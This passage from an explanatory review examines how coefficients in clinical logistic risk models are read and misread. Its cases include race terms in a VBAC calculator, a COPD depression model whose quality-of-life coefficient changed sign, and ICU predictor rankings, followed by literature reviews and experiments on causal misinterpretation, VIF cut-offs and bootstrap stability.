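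Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) criticised the calculator in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on race in clinical formulas. They pointed out that the original study had also found associations with marital status and insurance type, which the calculator left out. Readers might well take a race coefficient as a fact about a woman's body, though few would read an insurance coefficient that way. Vyas and colleagues also feared that lower estimates would discourage women of colour from attempting a vaginal birth. These women already had more caesareans than white women, so the calculator could help preserve the pattern in the data used to build it.

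Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) then published a version without race and ethnicity, in *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in term gestations*. This version adds treatment for chronic high blood pressure as a predictor and has an AUC of about 0.75, close to the original's.

The similar AUC shows that the calculator can rank women about as well overall without the two coefficients, but not that the coefficients were wrong as associations. If the original formula gave correct averages for each group, a formula that gives the same estimate to women who match on the other predictors must be too low for some and too high for others, compared with the outcomes of past births. In the example, the new estimate would fall between 60% and 75%. Part of the old difference may also remain if predictors such as weight and blood pressure differ between the groups.

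Whether to accept this depends on the purpose of the estimate. A hospital that wants to forecast how many caesareans it will perform has reason to keep any predictor that improves the forecast. A woman deciding whether to attempt a vaginal birth wants to know her chances with good care, and the average result for her ethnic group under past care may be a bad guide. The size of the coefficients therefore can't settle whether to remove race, which depends on how people use the calculator and what race stands for in the data.

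### A quality-of-life coefficient that changed sign

The birth calculator's critics and developers could discuss the same two numbers. But in the study of depressive symptoms mentioned earlier, *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, the coefficient itself changed between two groups of patients from the same hospital.

The patients had been admitted with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The lasso reduced 44 candidate predictors to four questionnaire scores, for physical function, mental health, environment and quality of life. Higher scores are better, and all four coefficients were negative. The researchers fitted a model with these scores in the first group and later refitted it in the second, both times with a weak ridge penalty. The table shows the results for quality of life, which patients rated from 1 to 5.

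| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 304 | 120 |
| Patients with depressive symptoms | 121 | 30 |
| Coefficient as the only predictor | −1.31 | −1.37 |
| Coefficient with the other three scores | −0.91 | +1.00 |
| Correlations with the other three scores | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Reported VIF | 1.03 | 3.93 |

With the other scores held fixed, each additional point for quality of life multiplies the odds of depressive symptoms by 0.40 in the first group and by 2.7 in the second. The unadjusted relation, however, was nearly the same in both groups. Depressive symptoms were most common among patients who rated their quality of life as 2 and much rarer among those who rated it as 4.

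The study cites VIFs below 1.2 for all variables in the first group as evidence that there was no collinearity. These values are hard to reconcile with its own correlations. Physical function and mental health have a correlation of 0.624, so by the usual formula each must have a VIF of at least 1/(1 − 0.624²), or 1.64, but the reported values are 1.16 and 1.15. The software may have calculated them from the weighted logistic model, which can give lower figures. Even a correct VIF of 1.0 would not have ruled out collinearity in the second group, because a VIF describes the correlations only in the data used to calculate it.

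The study calls the reversal an estimation artefact caused by the stronger correlations. It prints no standard errors for these coefficients, but the formula used for the two inflammation markers, VIF/(nw), gives a rough figure once we also divide by the variance of quality of life. In the second group, the average weight is about 0.1, judging by the accuracy of the predictions, and quality of life has a variance of 0.58:

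variance ≈ 3.93/(120 × 0.1 × 0.58) ≈ 0.56

The standard error is then about 0.75, and the coefficient's 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.5, so the positive sign could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole change from −0.91, which is more than twice its standard error by the same method. However, this coefficient changed the most of the four, and the approximation is poor with only 30 events.

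Suppression could also have reversed the sign. In the second group, quality of life has a correlation of −0.354 with depressive symptoms and 0.737 with mental health. In a linear regression with only mental health and quality of life as predictors, the formula from Nickerson and Brown gives quality of life a positive coefficient if the correlation between mental health and depressive symptoms is more negative than −0.354/0.737, or −0.48. In the first group, that correlation would have to be more negative than −0.92, which is hardly possible. The stronger correlation between the two scores in the second group could therefore reverse the sign even if each score's correlation with depressive symptoms were the same in both groups. In that case, the positive sign would be correct for patients with equal mental-health scores.

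The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the sign in the first group only weakly supports a statement about quality of life "independent" of the other scores.

The problem affected the model's predictions less. The original formula, with its negative coefficient, ranked patients equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.866 in each. In the second group, the AUC was 0.848 without the mental-health score and 0.852 without both that score and quality of life. The other scores apparently contained most of the useful information. However, the predicted risks matched the observed risks less well in the second group than in the first, so the stable AUC did not mean that the whole formula had transferred.

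The study nevertheless describes its four predictors as "actionable targets for clinical intervention" and suggests treatments for patients with low scores. This is a causal reading, which would be doubtful even if the coefficients were stable. Patients reported their quality of life and their depressive symptoms during the same hospital stay, and depression can make people rate their lives as worse. Rehabilitation or psychological therapy may well help these patients, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of those treatments.

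### Ranking predictors in intensive care

Ang, Nambiar and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator*, wanted to show doctors which factors contributed to a prediction. They used 36,330 records from a Boston hospital to predict death within 28 days of leaving intensive care, which occurred after 7.6% of the stays. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80. They called the predictors with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, the "most influential".

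The table lists the ten coefficients they published and their values in a second model, which they fitted with the lasso. The last column shows the first formula rewritten with a different comparison group, as explained below.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Lasso coefficient | Coefficient with cardiac surgery as the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery recovery unit | −1.176 | −1.362 | comparison |
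| Age | 0.586 | 0.494 | 0.586 |
| Trauma unit | −0.444 | dropped | 0.732 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.336 | 0.236 | 0.336 |
| Male sex | 0.325 | 0.023 | 0.325 |
| Surgical unit | −0.296 | dropped | 0.880 |
| Body mass index | −0.288 | −0.198 | −0.288 |
| Medical unit | 0.285 | 0.101 | 1.461 |
| Heart rate | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Haemoglobin | −0.198 | −0.123 | −0.198 |

A patient can be in only one of five units, so a model usually includes four of them as yes/no predictors and compares each with the fifth. Here the comparison group appears to be the coronary care unit. If so, the coefficient of −1.176 means that the predicted log-odds of death are 1.176 lower for a patient in the cardiac surgery unit than for an otherwise identical patient in coronary care.

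The developers could instead have compared every unit with cardiac surgery. The coefficient for coronary care would then be +1.176, and the other units' coefficients would also rise by 1.176. The intercept would fall by the same amount, so no patient's predicted risk would change. But the medical unit would move from eighth place to first, and four units would now rank above age. Because the ranking depends on the choice of comparison unit, it cannot show which predictor matters most, even within the formula.

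The ranking also mixes two scales. Ang and colleagues normalised measurements such as age, but apparently left care unit and sex as yes/no predictors. If a fifth of the patients were in the cardiac surgery unit, that predictor's standard deviation would be 0.4 and its standardised coefficient −0.47, smaller in size than the coefficient for age.

The coefficient for male sex has no sensible interpretation as an association. The model includes both creatinine and eGFR, and Ang and colleagues calculated eGFR with a standard equation from creatinine, age, sex and race. A man and a woman of the same age and race with the same creatinine therefore have different eGFRs. The coefficient compares men and women at equal eGFR, which is possible only if they differ in creatinine, age or race. When the lasso dropped both creatinine and eGFR, the coefficient for male sex fell from 0.325 to 0.023, while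 the AUC hardly changed, at 0.797. The lasso penalty also shrinks coefficients, so the overlap between these variables may not explain the whole fall, but 0.325 was clearly not a stable measure of how much sex matters.

Ang and colleagues' data preparation may also have affected the coefficients. Because deaths were rare, they added artificial patients who had "died" until the two outcomes were balanced. The program created each one by mixing the measurements of two similar patients who had died, and gave it the most common care unit among several such patients. If few deaths occurred after cardiac surgery, that unit would seldom be the most common, so its share of the artificial deaths would be even smaller than its share of the real ones. This could make its coefficient too negative. The reported uncertainties do not account for this risk, since they show only how much the results varied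 across 30 training runs.

Ang and colleagues' better argument for their ranking is that different kinds of model agreed. The cardiac surgery unit, age and blood urea nitrogen were among the top five predictors in the logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. This is good evidence that the three predictors help to forecast death in this hospital's records, and it makes it unlikely that they rank highly only because of the form of the logistic model. However, all four models learned from the same patients, so they would share any confounding, and their agreement does not show whether the predictors affect the risk of death. For example, patients recovering from planned heart surgery have usually been judged fit enough for an operation, so moving a patient with severe pneumonia into their unit would not lower his risk to theirs.

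Length of stay ranked first in the decision tree and the random forest, but it was not among the top ten coefficients in the logistic regression, and its lasso coefficient was only 0.063. One possible reason is that its relation with risk is curved. A tree can represent a curved relation, but a single coefficient fitted to one can be near zero, as in the earlier example of body mass index.

Ang and colleagues say that doctors should pay special attention to predictors with large coefficients when examining a patient's result. This is a reasonable way to check the arithmetic if the doctor also considers how far the patient's values are from average. In the abstract, they make a stronger claim by referring to "underlying factors that influence" mortality risk. The ranking of coefficients does not support that claim, and the researchers leave causal models to future research.

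### Why these cases give no rate

Four cases cannot show how often published coefficients mislead readers, because people write about the coefficients that surprise or offend them. A coefficient with the expected sign attracts little attention, even if it is far too large or too small. Caruana and colleagues questioned three signs in a model with 46 predictors, but nobody had independent evidence about the other 43, so 3 in 46 cannot be treated as an error rate.

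These cases also don't show how much harm such problems cause. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma problem before any patient was sent home because of it, and the objection to the birth calculator was about what its estimates might lead women and doctors to do. To find out how common such problems are, researchers would have to choose published models without knowing their coefficients, then check every coefficient against evidence from outside the model. Counting misleading statements would be easier, since it requires only a sample of papers and a clear definition of what their data can support.

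## How authors and readers interpret coefficients: literature reviews, surveys and experiments

Researchers can count misleading statements about coefficients by comparing a paper's conclusions with its aim. A prediction study should not conclude that changing a predictor would change the outcome, and a causal study should adjust for variables chosen to remove confounding.

### Causal claims in prediction studies

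Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, applied this standard to 180 observational studies, 30 each from cardiology, clinical epidemiology, neurology, nephrology, surgery, and general and internal medicine. In each field they started with the January 2018 issues of the highest-ranked journal and moved down the ranking until they had 30 papers.

They searched each paper's research question, statistical approach, presentation of results and discussion for elements that belong only to prediction, such as a measure of how well the model ranks patients, or only to causal research, such as adjustment for confounding. They classified a paper with both as a mixture, unless it pursued two separate aims correctly. They did not count reporting a prediction model's odds ratios as a causal claim.

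Forty-six papers (26%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 33%) mixed the two, including 28 of the 127 causal studies and 18 of the 47 prediction studies. In the causal studies, the usual mistake was to let p-values or a stepwise procedure choose the adjustment variables, which can remove a confounder or keep a mediator. In the prediction studies, the usual mistake was to interpret predictors causally, which happened in 14 of the 47 (30%). With so few studies, the share among prediction studies in similar journals could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Many of the 14 listed the predictors that a patient could change and then suggested changing them.

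One of the 14 presented a dementia risk score based on the Framingham Heart Study. Its developers screened candidate predictors one at a time and kept seven, including age, diabetes, stroke and body mass index. They wrote that a higher body mass index had "some protective effects" and that the score could help people prevent or delay dementia. The coefficient supports neither claim. If people lose weight in the years before a diagnosis, a low body mass index could be an early sign of dementia. The model also includes diabetes and stroke, which mediate obesity's effect. Ramspek and colleagues worry that readers could conclude that obesity is good for their health.

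These figures depend heavily on the judgement of one researcher, who classified the papers and consulted a second about only 15 of them, so we do not know how often two readers would have agreed. The sample also included Cox models, so 30% is not the rate for logistic risk models alone. The papers came from highly ranked journals, and journals with higher impact factors tended to have fewer mixed papers, so the problem may be more common in lower-ranked journals. None of the 30 papers from general and internal medicine journals mixed the two aims, but 40% did in the worst field. Ramspek and colleagues accept that mixing the aims does not always lead to a wrong conclusion.

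### A higher count in tuberculosis research

Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, adapted the same questions for a narrower review. They searched for cohort studies from 2018 to 2023 that followed people with drug-resistant tuberculosis, included HIV status in the analysis and reported treatment outcomes. Two reviewers independently assessed each of the 40 articles and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking senior colleagues.

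In one literature review, 32 articles (80%) mixed prediction with causal interpretation. One of them described smoking as a "predictor" of poor outcomes, with an odds ratio of 5.1, but its discussion listed uncontrolled confounding as a limitation. Confounding is a limitation here only if the results were meant causally.

The change from predictive to causal language usually came late in the article. The statistical approach was purely predictive in 27 articles, but the discussion was purely predictive in only two. The discussion was causal throughout in 20 articles and switched between causal and predictive terms in 17. A reader who went straight to the discussion would often not have known that the model was built for prediction.

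| | Ramspek and colleagues | Romo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 180 from six medical fields | 40 on drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Journals | Highly ranked | Any in the MEDLINE database |
| Assessors | One, with a second for 15 papers | Two for every paper |
| Papers that mixed the aims | 46 (26%) | 32 (80%) |
| Prediction papers that read predictors causally | 14 of 47 (30%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
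| Prediction papers that proposed changing a predictor | Included in the row above | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last two rows need care because Ramspek and colleagues counted a proposal to change a predictor as a causal interpretation, whereas Romo and colleagues counted it separately. Fourteen tuberculosis articles did both, so 20 of the 30 (67%) did at least one. This is the fairer figure to compare with 30%, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

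Part of the gap probably comes from how the two groups classified their papers. Romo and colleagues counted an article as predictive if it had a predictive research question or used a predictive method, and only 17 of their 30 predictive articles had such a question. Ramspek and colleagues might have classed some of the others as causal studies with badly chosen adjustment variables. Romo and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that highly ranked journals may review statistical methods more strictly. The 80% figure comes from a sample of 40 articles on one narrow topic, so it is a poor estimate for medicine as a whole, and 26% is probably too low for ordinary journals.

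Both groups recommend involving people trained in research methods. In the larger review, 10 of the 68 papers with an epidemiology department among their affiliations mixed the aims (15%), compared with 36 of the other 112 (32%). Romo and colleagues cite this difference to support their advice. The advice is sensible, but the difference is an association and may have other explanations, because papers with an epidemiology affiliation may also come from better-funded teams or go to stricter journals.

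Mistakes of this kind can have effects beyond the paper in which they appear. Romo and colleagues cite the finding that smokers appeared to be protected against covid-19, which they say led to unproductive research into nicotine and possibly to more smoking during the pandemic.

### Causal claims without causal words

An author can make a causal claim without using the word "cause". *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) examined 66 articles that used regression to study risk factors, published in 2020 and 2021 in the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and their associated journals. The aim of 58 articles was to explain an outcome. Of these, 32 used logistic regression, and all 32 reported odds ratios.

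"Risk factor" can mean a cause, a predictor or something that is more common among people with a disease. Reinhammar and Waernbaum describe three ways authors gave the term a causal meaning without saying so. Some applied it to an established cause, such as sugary snacks in a study of tooth decay. Others treated a risk factor as something to act on. A third group reasoned from cause to consequence, as in an article that called planned caesarean section a risk factor for breathing trouble in newborns and predicted that more caesareans would inevitably mean more affected babies.

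Few of the articles had analyses designed to support such claims. Thirteen of the 58 used stepwise selection, and only three included a diagram of the assumed causal structure. One of the two reviewers assessed all the articles, so these counts have the same weakness as those of Ramspek and colleagues.

Journal rules may encourage the ambiguity. According to Reinhammar and Waernbaum, *JAMA* allows causal language only in reports of randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. Authors with a causal question therefore write about "associations", then treat them as causes when they make recommendations. In the tuberculosis review, 17 of the 40 articles had an unclear research question, often for this reason. Ramspek and colleagues argue that authors should be free to state a causal aim, as do Romo and colleagues. This seems right, because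 readers can check whether a model suits its aim only if the aim is clear.

Counts of causal wording alone are harder to interpret. They are not error rates, because some of the studies counted may have justified their wording with a suitable design. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, found causal wording even in observational studies that had not set out to investigate a particular exposure and outcome. It cites earlier reviews in human medicine, one of which found causal language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition. Another found that 48% of 60 long-term studies used it consistently and a further 20% used it in places.

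### What readers infer from a stepwise model

Readers can also add a causal interpretation that the analysis does not support. Zalpuri's doctoral thesis on blood transfusion, *R-FACT Study* (2013), describes a survey of attendees at an international transfusion conference in 2012. The respondents included specialists, clinicians and researchers, and about 35% had a doctorate. Each read an invented abstract, modelled on a real one, for a study that used stepwise logistic regression to relate transfusions to clinical outcomes. They then marked seven statements about it "agree", "disagree" or "do not know".

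Transfusion is a good subject for such a test because sicker patients receive more blood and are more likely to die. This makes severity of illness a confounder, and a stepwise procedure may drop it.

Almost 60% of respondents agreed with one causal interpretation of the model, and at least 45% agreed with another. Between 35% and 50% agreed with each of four statements that treated prediction methods as suitable for a causal question. Only 17 people judged all seven statements correctly.

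Ramspek and colleagues cite this survey as showing that 60% of 435 attendees accepted a causal reading, but only 351 of the 435 answered the first statement and 298 answered all seven. The figure of almost 60% is for the last statement. If it counts only those who answered, which seems likely, about 175 people accepted the causal reading, or 40% of everyone who took part. Those who stopped early may have been less sure of their statistics, or just busy. Zalpuri concedes that many respondents may have misunderstood the wording of one statement, so the score of 17 may also make them look worse than they were. Even so, a large share of a well-educated audience gave a causal interpretation to a model that could not identify causes.

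*Communicating the magnitude of treatment effects* reports on a survey of 531 staff and trainees in family and internal medicine in eight countries, who judged the size of hypothetical treatment effects on chronic pain. They understood risk differences best, followed by relative risks. This fits the earlier advice to describe a coefficient as a change in probability, but it is indirect evidence. According to the published version, *Do clinicians understand the size of treatment effects?* (2016), the six formats compared did not include odds ratios.

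Readers also misinterpret uncertain estimates. In *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues asked internal medicine physicians about effects with wide confidence intervals. When the interval included zero effect, fewer than 20% recognised that the results still pointed to some effect. Correlated predictors often have wide intervals that include zero. In the earlier example, a typical interval for each of the two inflammation markers would be about −0.6 to 1.2, so a reader who made the same mistake would dismiss both.

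### Predicting a model's output from its coefficients

The errors so far concern associations and causes, but the model reading needs only arithmetic. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial intelligence researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan could do it. They invited 101 people, of whom 46 responded, and analysed the answers of the 36 who had completed the training examples and enough of the test.

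Each test question showed a logistic regression with two predictors beside a linearised version of it, whose coefficients give changes in probability directly. Respondents saw the intercept and coefficients of both models, a pair of predictor values and the resulting outputs. One predictor then changed, and they had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "don't know" about the size. Six such questions followed three training examples that showed how the outputs responded to various changes.

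| Task | How much more often respondents were right about the linearised model (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the change | 3 to 16 percentage points |
| Size of the change | 23 to 50 percentage points |

When asked about the size of the change in the logistic model, respondents most often answered "don't know" and least often answered correctly. Most answers to this question for the linearised model were correct. The difference on direction is harder to explain, because the two models' coefficients always have the same signs. Perhaps some respondents did not trust the signs when they could not make sense of the sizes.

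Much of the difficulty with size comes from a natural mistake: a respondent might multiply the coefficient by the change in the predictor and read the product as a change in probability. This works for the linearised model, but in a logistic model the product is at least four times the true change, because the slope of the risk curve is never steeper than a quarter of the coefficient.

However, Dervovic and colleagues did not tell the respondents what kind of models they were looking at, so respondents had to work out from the training examples that one model used log-odds. A doctor reading a published risk model knows that it is a logistic regression and can look up the formula or use a calculator. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coefficients alone are not a sufficient explanation, even for specialists. It is weaker evidence that the same people would fail if they knew the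 formula, and it did not test clinicians.

Respondents did not seem to notice how differently they had performed with the two models. Most said neither was easier to use, while 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers coefficients as explanations should check that users understand them.

### The linearised model as a remedy

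The linearised version replaces the S-shaped risk curve with three straight pieces: a flat line at 0, a sloping line and a flat line at 1. Dervovic and colleagues chose the slope that brings the pieces as close as possible to the curve, as measured by squared error. The result is

linearised risk = 0.5 + log-odds/5.2

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Developers do not have to refit the model. They divide every coefficient by 5.2, and each one then gives a change in probability.

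In the invented admission model, the coefficient for heart failure becomes 0.80/5.2, or 15 percentage points. Each regular medicine adds 1.9 points and each year over 65 adds 0.8. These figures are easy to use, but the table shows how using them affects the risks.

| Patient | Log-odds | Logistic risk | Linearised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, eight medicines, heart failure | −0.8 | 31% | 35% |
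| Aged 80, eight medicines, no heart failure | −1.6 | 17% | 19% |
| Aged 65, no medicines, heart failure | −2.2 | 10% | 8% |
| Aged 65, no medicines, no heart failure | −3.0 | 5% | 0% |

The approximation is fairly good for the woman of 80. Heart failure adds 15 percentage points to her linearised risk and 14 to her logistic risk. It is much worse for the patient of 65, because the sloping line reaches zero at a logistic risk of about 7%. The approximation assigns a risk of exactly 0 to everyone below that and exactly 1 to everyone above 93%.

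Dervovic and colleagues measured how linearising affected predictions on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets, 13 of which were slices of a single lending dataset. Linearising reduced the AUC by no more than about 0.003, and the average error between predicted and observed risks grew by about 0.005. But in the lending data, around 80% of the predictions from the more elaborate linearised models were exactly 0 or 1.

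That would be a serious problem in many clinical models. A hospital that wants to send home pneumonia patients with a risk of death below 1% could not use a formula that gives the same estimate for risks of 0.5% and 6%. Dervovic and colleagues suggest replacing 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range, which removes the false certainty but still gives all these patients the same risk. They also suggest a gentler slope, which reaches zero at a lower risk but fits the curve less well elsewhere.

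The remedy therefore suits models whose risks mostly fall between about 10% and 90%. For rarer outcomes, it is safer to keep the logistic formula and show how the predicted risk changes for a particular patient. The linearised coefficient helps only with the model reading.

### Whether visible coefficients help people notice errors

Advocates of transparent models expect users who can see the formula to notice when it makes mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, so they did not have to deal with log-odds.

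In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model predicted apartment prices from either two predictors, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. The predictions were almost always the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then gave their own estimate of the price.

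Participants who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions, which supports one claim made for short, visible formulas. But when estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than participants given an eight-predictor model with hidden coefficients, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

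The experiment ended by testing whether participants would notice an error by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people, where all the prices were a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far participants moved away from the model's price.

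Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with visible coefficients then did no worse at correcting the error. A fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the explanation more directly by warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people less likely to correct the price if they saw no warning. There was no significant difference among those who were warned, though a small one is still possible for the most extreme apartment.

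A second explanation is that people who had just guessed the model's high price accurately then stuck to it. This may have contributed to the problem in the first two experiments, but it cannot fully explain the problem, which remained in the fourth experiment even without the guessing step.

In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates of their own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is less certain than their main results. One coefficient, for the total number of rooms, was negative because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that some participants may have taken the minus sign for a mistake and trusted the model less.

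These results may not carry over to a hospital. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, and a doctor would probably notice an impossible blood pressure faster than the participants noticed an extra bathroom. But doctors are also short of time, and a table of coefficients gives them one more thing to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that software should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first and hide the coefficients until users ask for them. Of these proposals, their experiments best support flagging unusual cases.

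The researchers do not recommend giving up transparent models. They designed the misleading apartments by looking at the coefficients, which showed at once that the formula would overprice extra bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients helped them search the formula for weak points, although it hindered participants who were working through one apartment after another.

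## Tests of whether a coefficient can be trusted

No single test covers all three readings of a coefficient. Running the formula is enough to check the model reading. The associational reading also requires that a new sample of patients would give much the same coefficient, and the causal reading requires evidence from outside the model.

To check a formula, a reader can calculate one patient's risk by hand and compare it with the developers' calculator or a worked example. If the two differ, the cause is usually a unit, the comparison group of a category or the intercept. Some publications omit information needed for this check. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 57,677 stays at one Chinese hospital to predict readmission within 15 days. Its table of odds ratios has no intercept and gives only a p-value for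 the diagnosis codes, so a reader cannot calculate anyone's risk from it. Even when a hand calculation matches, the formula may not fit what happens to patients.

### Cut-offs for the variance inflation factor

Many developers calculate the variance inflation factor (VIF) of each predictor and worry only if one exceeds 5 or 10. In *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, O'Brien (2007) notes that the "rule of 10" appears in both scholarly articles and advanced textbooks, but argues that VIFs of 10, 20 or even 40 are not by themselves a reason to discount a regression's results. O'Brien also warns that the usual remedies, such as dropping or combining predictors, can do more harm than the collinearity.

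The main objection to a fixed cut-off for the variance inflation factor (VIF) is that it ignores sample size. *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) reports simulations with VIFs from 1 to 50 and samples from 100 to 100,000. Even a VIF below 2 was a problem at about 100 observations, but with 50,000 or more, the estimates stayed reliable at a VIF of 50.

For the readmission model, Guan and colleagues adopted a VIF limit of 10 but accepted a value above it. Length of stay initially had a VIF of 11.69 and total cost had one of 15.57. They replaced cost with its logarithm, which lowered the two values to 2.03 and 10.44. They argued that 10.44 was acceptable because the sample was large, the overlap was inherent in the payment system, and slightly unstable coefficients do little damage to predictions.

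The argument about sample size is sound. The published interval for cost implies a coefficient of −0.48 with a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error is probably too small because some patients had repeated stays, but the coefficient is very unlikely to be negative because of sampling error.

The VIFs look doubtful. Taking the logarithm of cost raised the VIF of age from 3.61 to 8.86. By the usual formula, this would mean that cost, length of stay, surgery and the number of diagnoses together explain 89% of the variation in age, which is hard to believe. A likely explanation is that the software left out the intercept, as some programs do unless the user adds one. Without an intercept, two predictors whose values all lie well above zero, such as age and the logarithm of cost, look collinear even if they are unrelated.

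A coefficient with a stable sign can still be hard to interpret. Median cost was 33,317 yuan for readmitted patients and 11,591 for the others, yet the adjusted odds ratio for cost is 0.62. The direction reverses because the adjusted ratio compares patients with the same length of stay and the same values of the other predictors. Median stay was 91 days for readmitted patients and 20 for the others. Dividing median cost by median stay gives about 370 yuan a day for readmitted patients and 580 for the others, so among patients with equal stays, those with lower costs may well be more likely to be readmitted.

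The upper quartile of the readmitted patients' stays is 92 days, almost exactly a quarter of a year, and the diagnoses with the highest odds include intellectual disability and schizophrenia. Perhaps the hospital discharged and readmitted long-stay psychiatric patients on a schedule. If so, the coefficients for cost and length of stay partly reflect an administrative routine, which a VIF cannot detect.

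A low VIF does not settle the matter either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) attacks the habit of using a value below the cut-off to dismiss concerns about collinearity, since it adds nothing to the credibility of significant results among correlated variables. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's warning to models that are wrong in some other way, for instance because they omit a variable. In a linear regression, suppose an unmeasured cause adds 0.5 to the outcome per unit and has a covariance of 0.02 with the part of a standardised predictor that the other predictors cannot reproduce. The bias in that predictor's coefficient is

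0.5 × 0.02 × VIF

or 0.01 at a VIF of 1 and 0.10 at a VIF of 10.3. More patients will not reduce it. The reassuring simulation results for large samples therefore apply only when the model is otherwise right.

The condition number, which measures collinearity across a whole model, has no firmer cut-offs. In the studies that García-García and colleagues reviewed, some researchers used a cut-off of 10 and others used 30 or 100. Abbasi and Kibria (2025) used 30 for one dataset and 10 for another in the same paper, without explaining why.

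### Refitting the model on resampled patients

The bootstrap measures instability directly. For a model with automatic selection, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw as many patients as the original sample has, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole development on this resample, including the choice of penalty and predictors.
3. Record which predictors the model kept, with their signs and coefficients.
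4. Do this about 1,000 times.
5. Report how often each predictor stayed in, how often its coefficient was positive or negative, and the range that contains the middle 95% of its values.

A coefficient fails if, across resamples, its sign often changes or the lasso often drops its predictor. But when two markers are nearly identical, the lasso may keep only one of them each time, so each may appear in only half of the resamples. The developer should therefore also count how often the lasso keeps at least one of them.

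Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, applied the bootstrap to data from 58 patients with spinal disc problems. Scans showed a bulging disc in 15 patients and a more displaced disc, which was the outcome, in 43. The five predictors came from tests of movement and muscle activity. Of 1,000 resamples, 997 gave usable estimates. The coefficients in the table are per standard deviation.

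| Predictor | Coefficient | Middle 95% of resamples | Same sign | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right difference in straight-leg raise | 1.54 | 0.42 to 5.74 | 99.9% | 2.15 |
| Left-right difference in sideways bending | −1.54 | −5.68 to −0.53 | 99.8% | 1.91 |
| Left-right difference in hip muscle activity | −1.25 | −4.27 to −0.39 | 99.7% | 1.37 |
| Backward bending | 0.90 | 0.07 to 3.70 | 98.4% | 1.24 |
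| Muscle activity beside the spine, right | −0.79 | −3.32 to 0.04 | 97.0% | 1.29 |

The signs hardly ever changed, but the sizes are very uncertain. For straight-leg raise, the interval corresponds to odds ratios from 1.5 to about 310. All five VIFs are far below 5, so a VIF cut-off would flag none of these coefficients, but it would flag the much more precise one for hospital cost. The sizes are uncertain because the sample is small. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo recommend dividing the number of patients in the smaller outcome group by the number of estimated coefficients. Here that gives 15/5, or 3, while the usual minimum is 10 or 20.

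A coefficient that keeps the same sign in 97% of resamples is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, that percentage corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. The coefficient of a predictor unrelated to the outcome would keep its sign in 75% of resamples on average, and one in ten such coefficients would keep it in at least 95%.

The left-right difference in straight-leg raise has the most stable sign in the table, but its average is nearly the same in both groups, at 25.6 degrees in patients with the more displaced discs and 24.3 in the others. Its coefficient becomes large only after adjustment for the other predictors, especially the difference in sideways bending, with which it is correlated. This could be suppression, or a chance pattern in the sample of 58 patients that recurs in most resamples.

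Yuan and colleagues chose the five predictors from the full dataset and kept them fixed, so their resamples leave out the uncertainty from selection. They acknowledge this limit and call the associations hypothesis-generating, which seems right. They also bootstrapped an unpenalised regression, whereas their predictions came from a separate ridge model. Even a bootstrap that repeated every modelling step would draw on the same patient records, so any errors in how the hospital recorded a diagnosis would carry over into the resamples.

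### Refitting in other hospitals and later years

A harder test is to estimate the coefficient again in new patients, with the same predictors and units, and compare the difference between the two estimates with the standard error of that difference. Developers often apply the old formula to the new patients instead and report its AUC, which can stay high even if the new data would give different coefficients.

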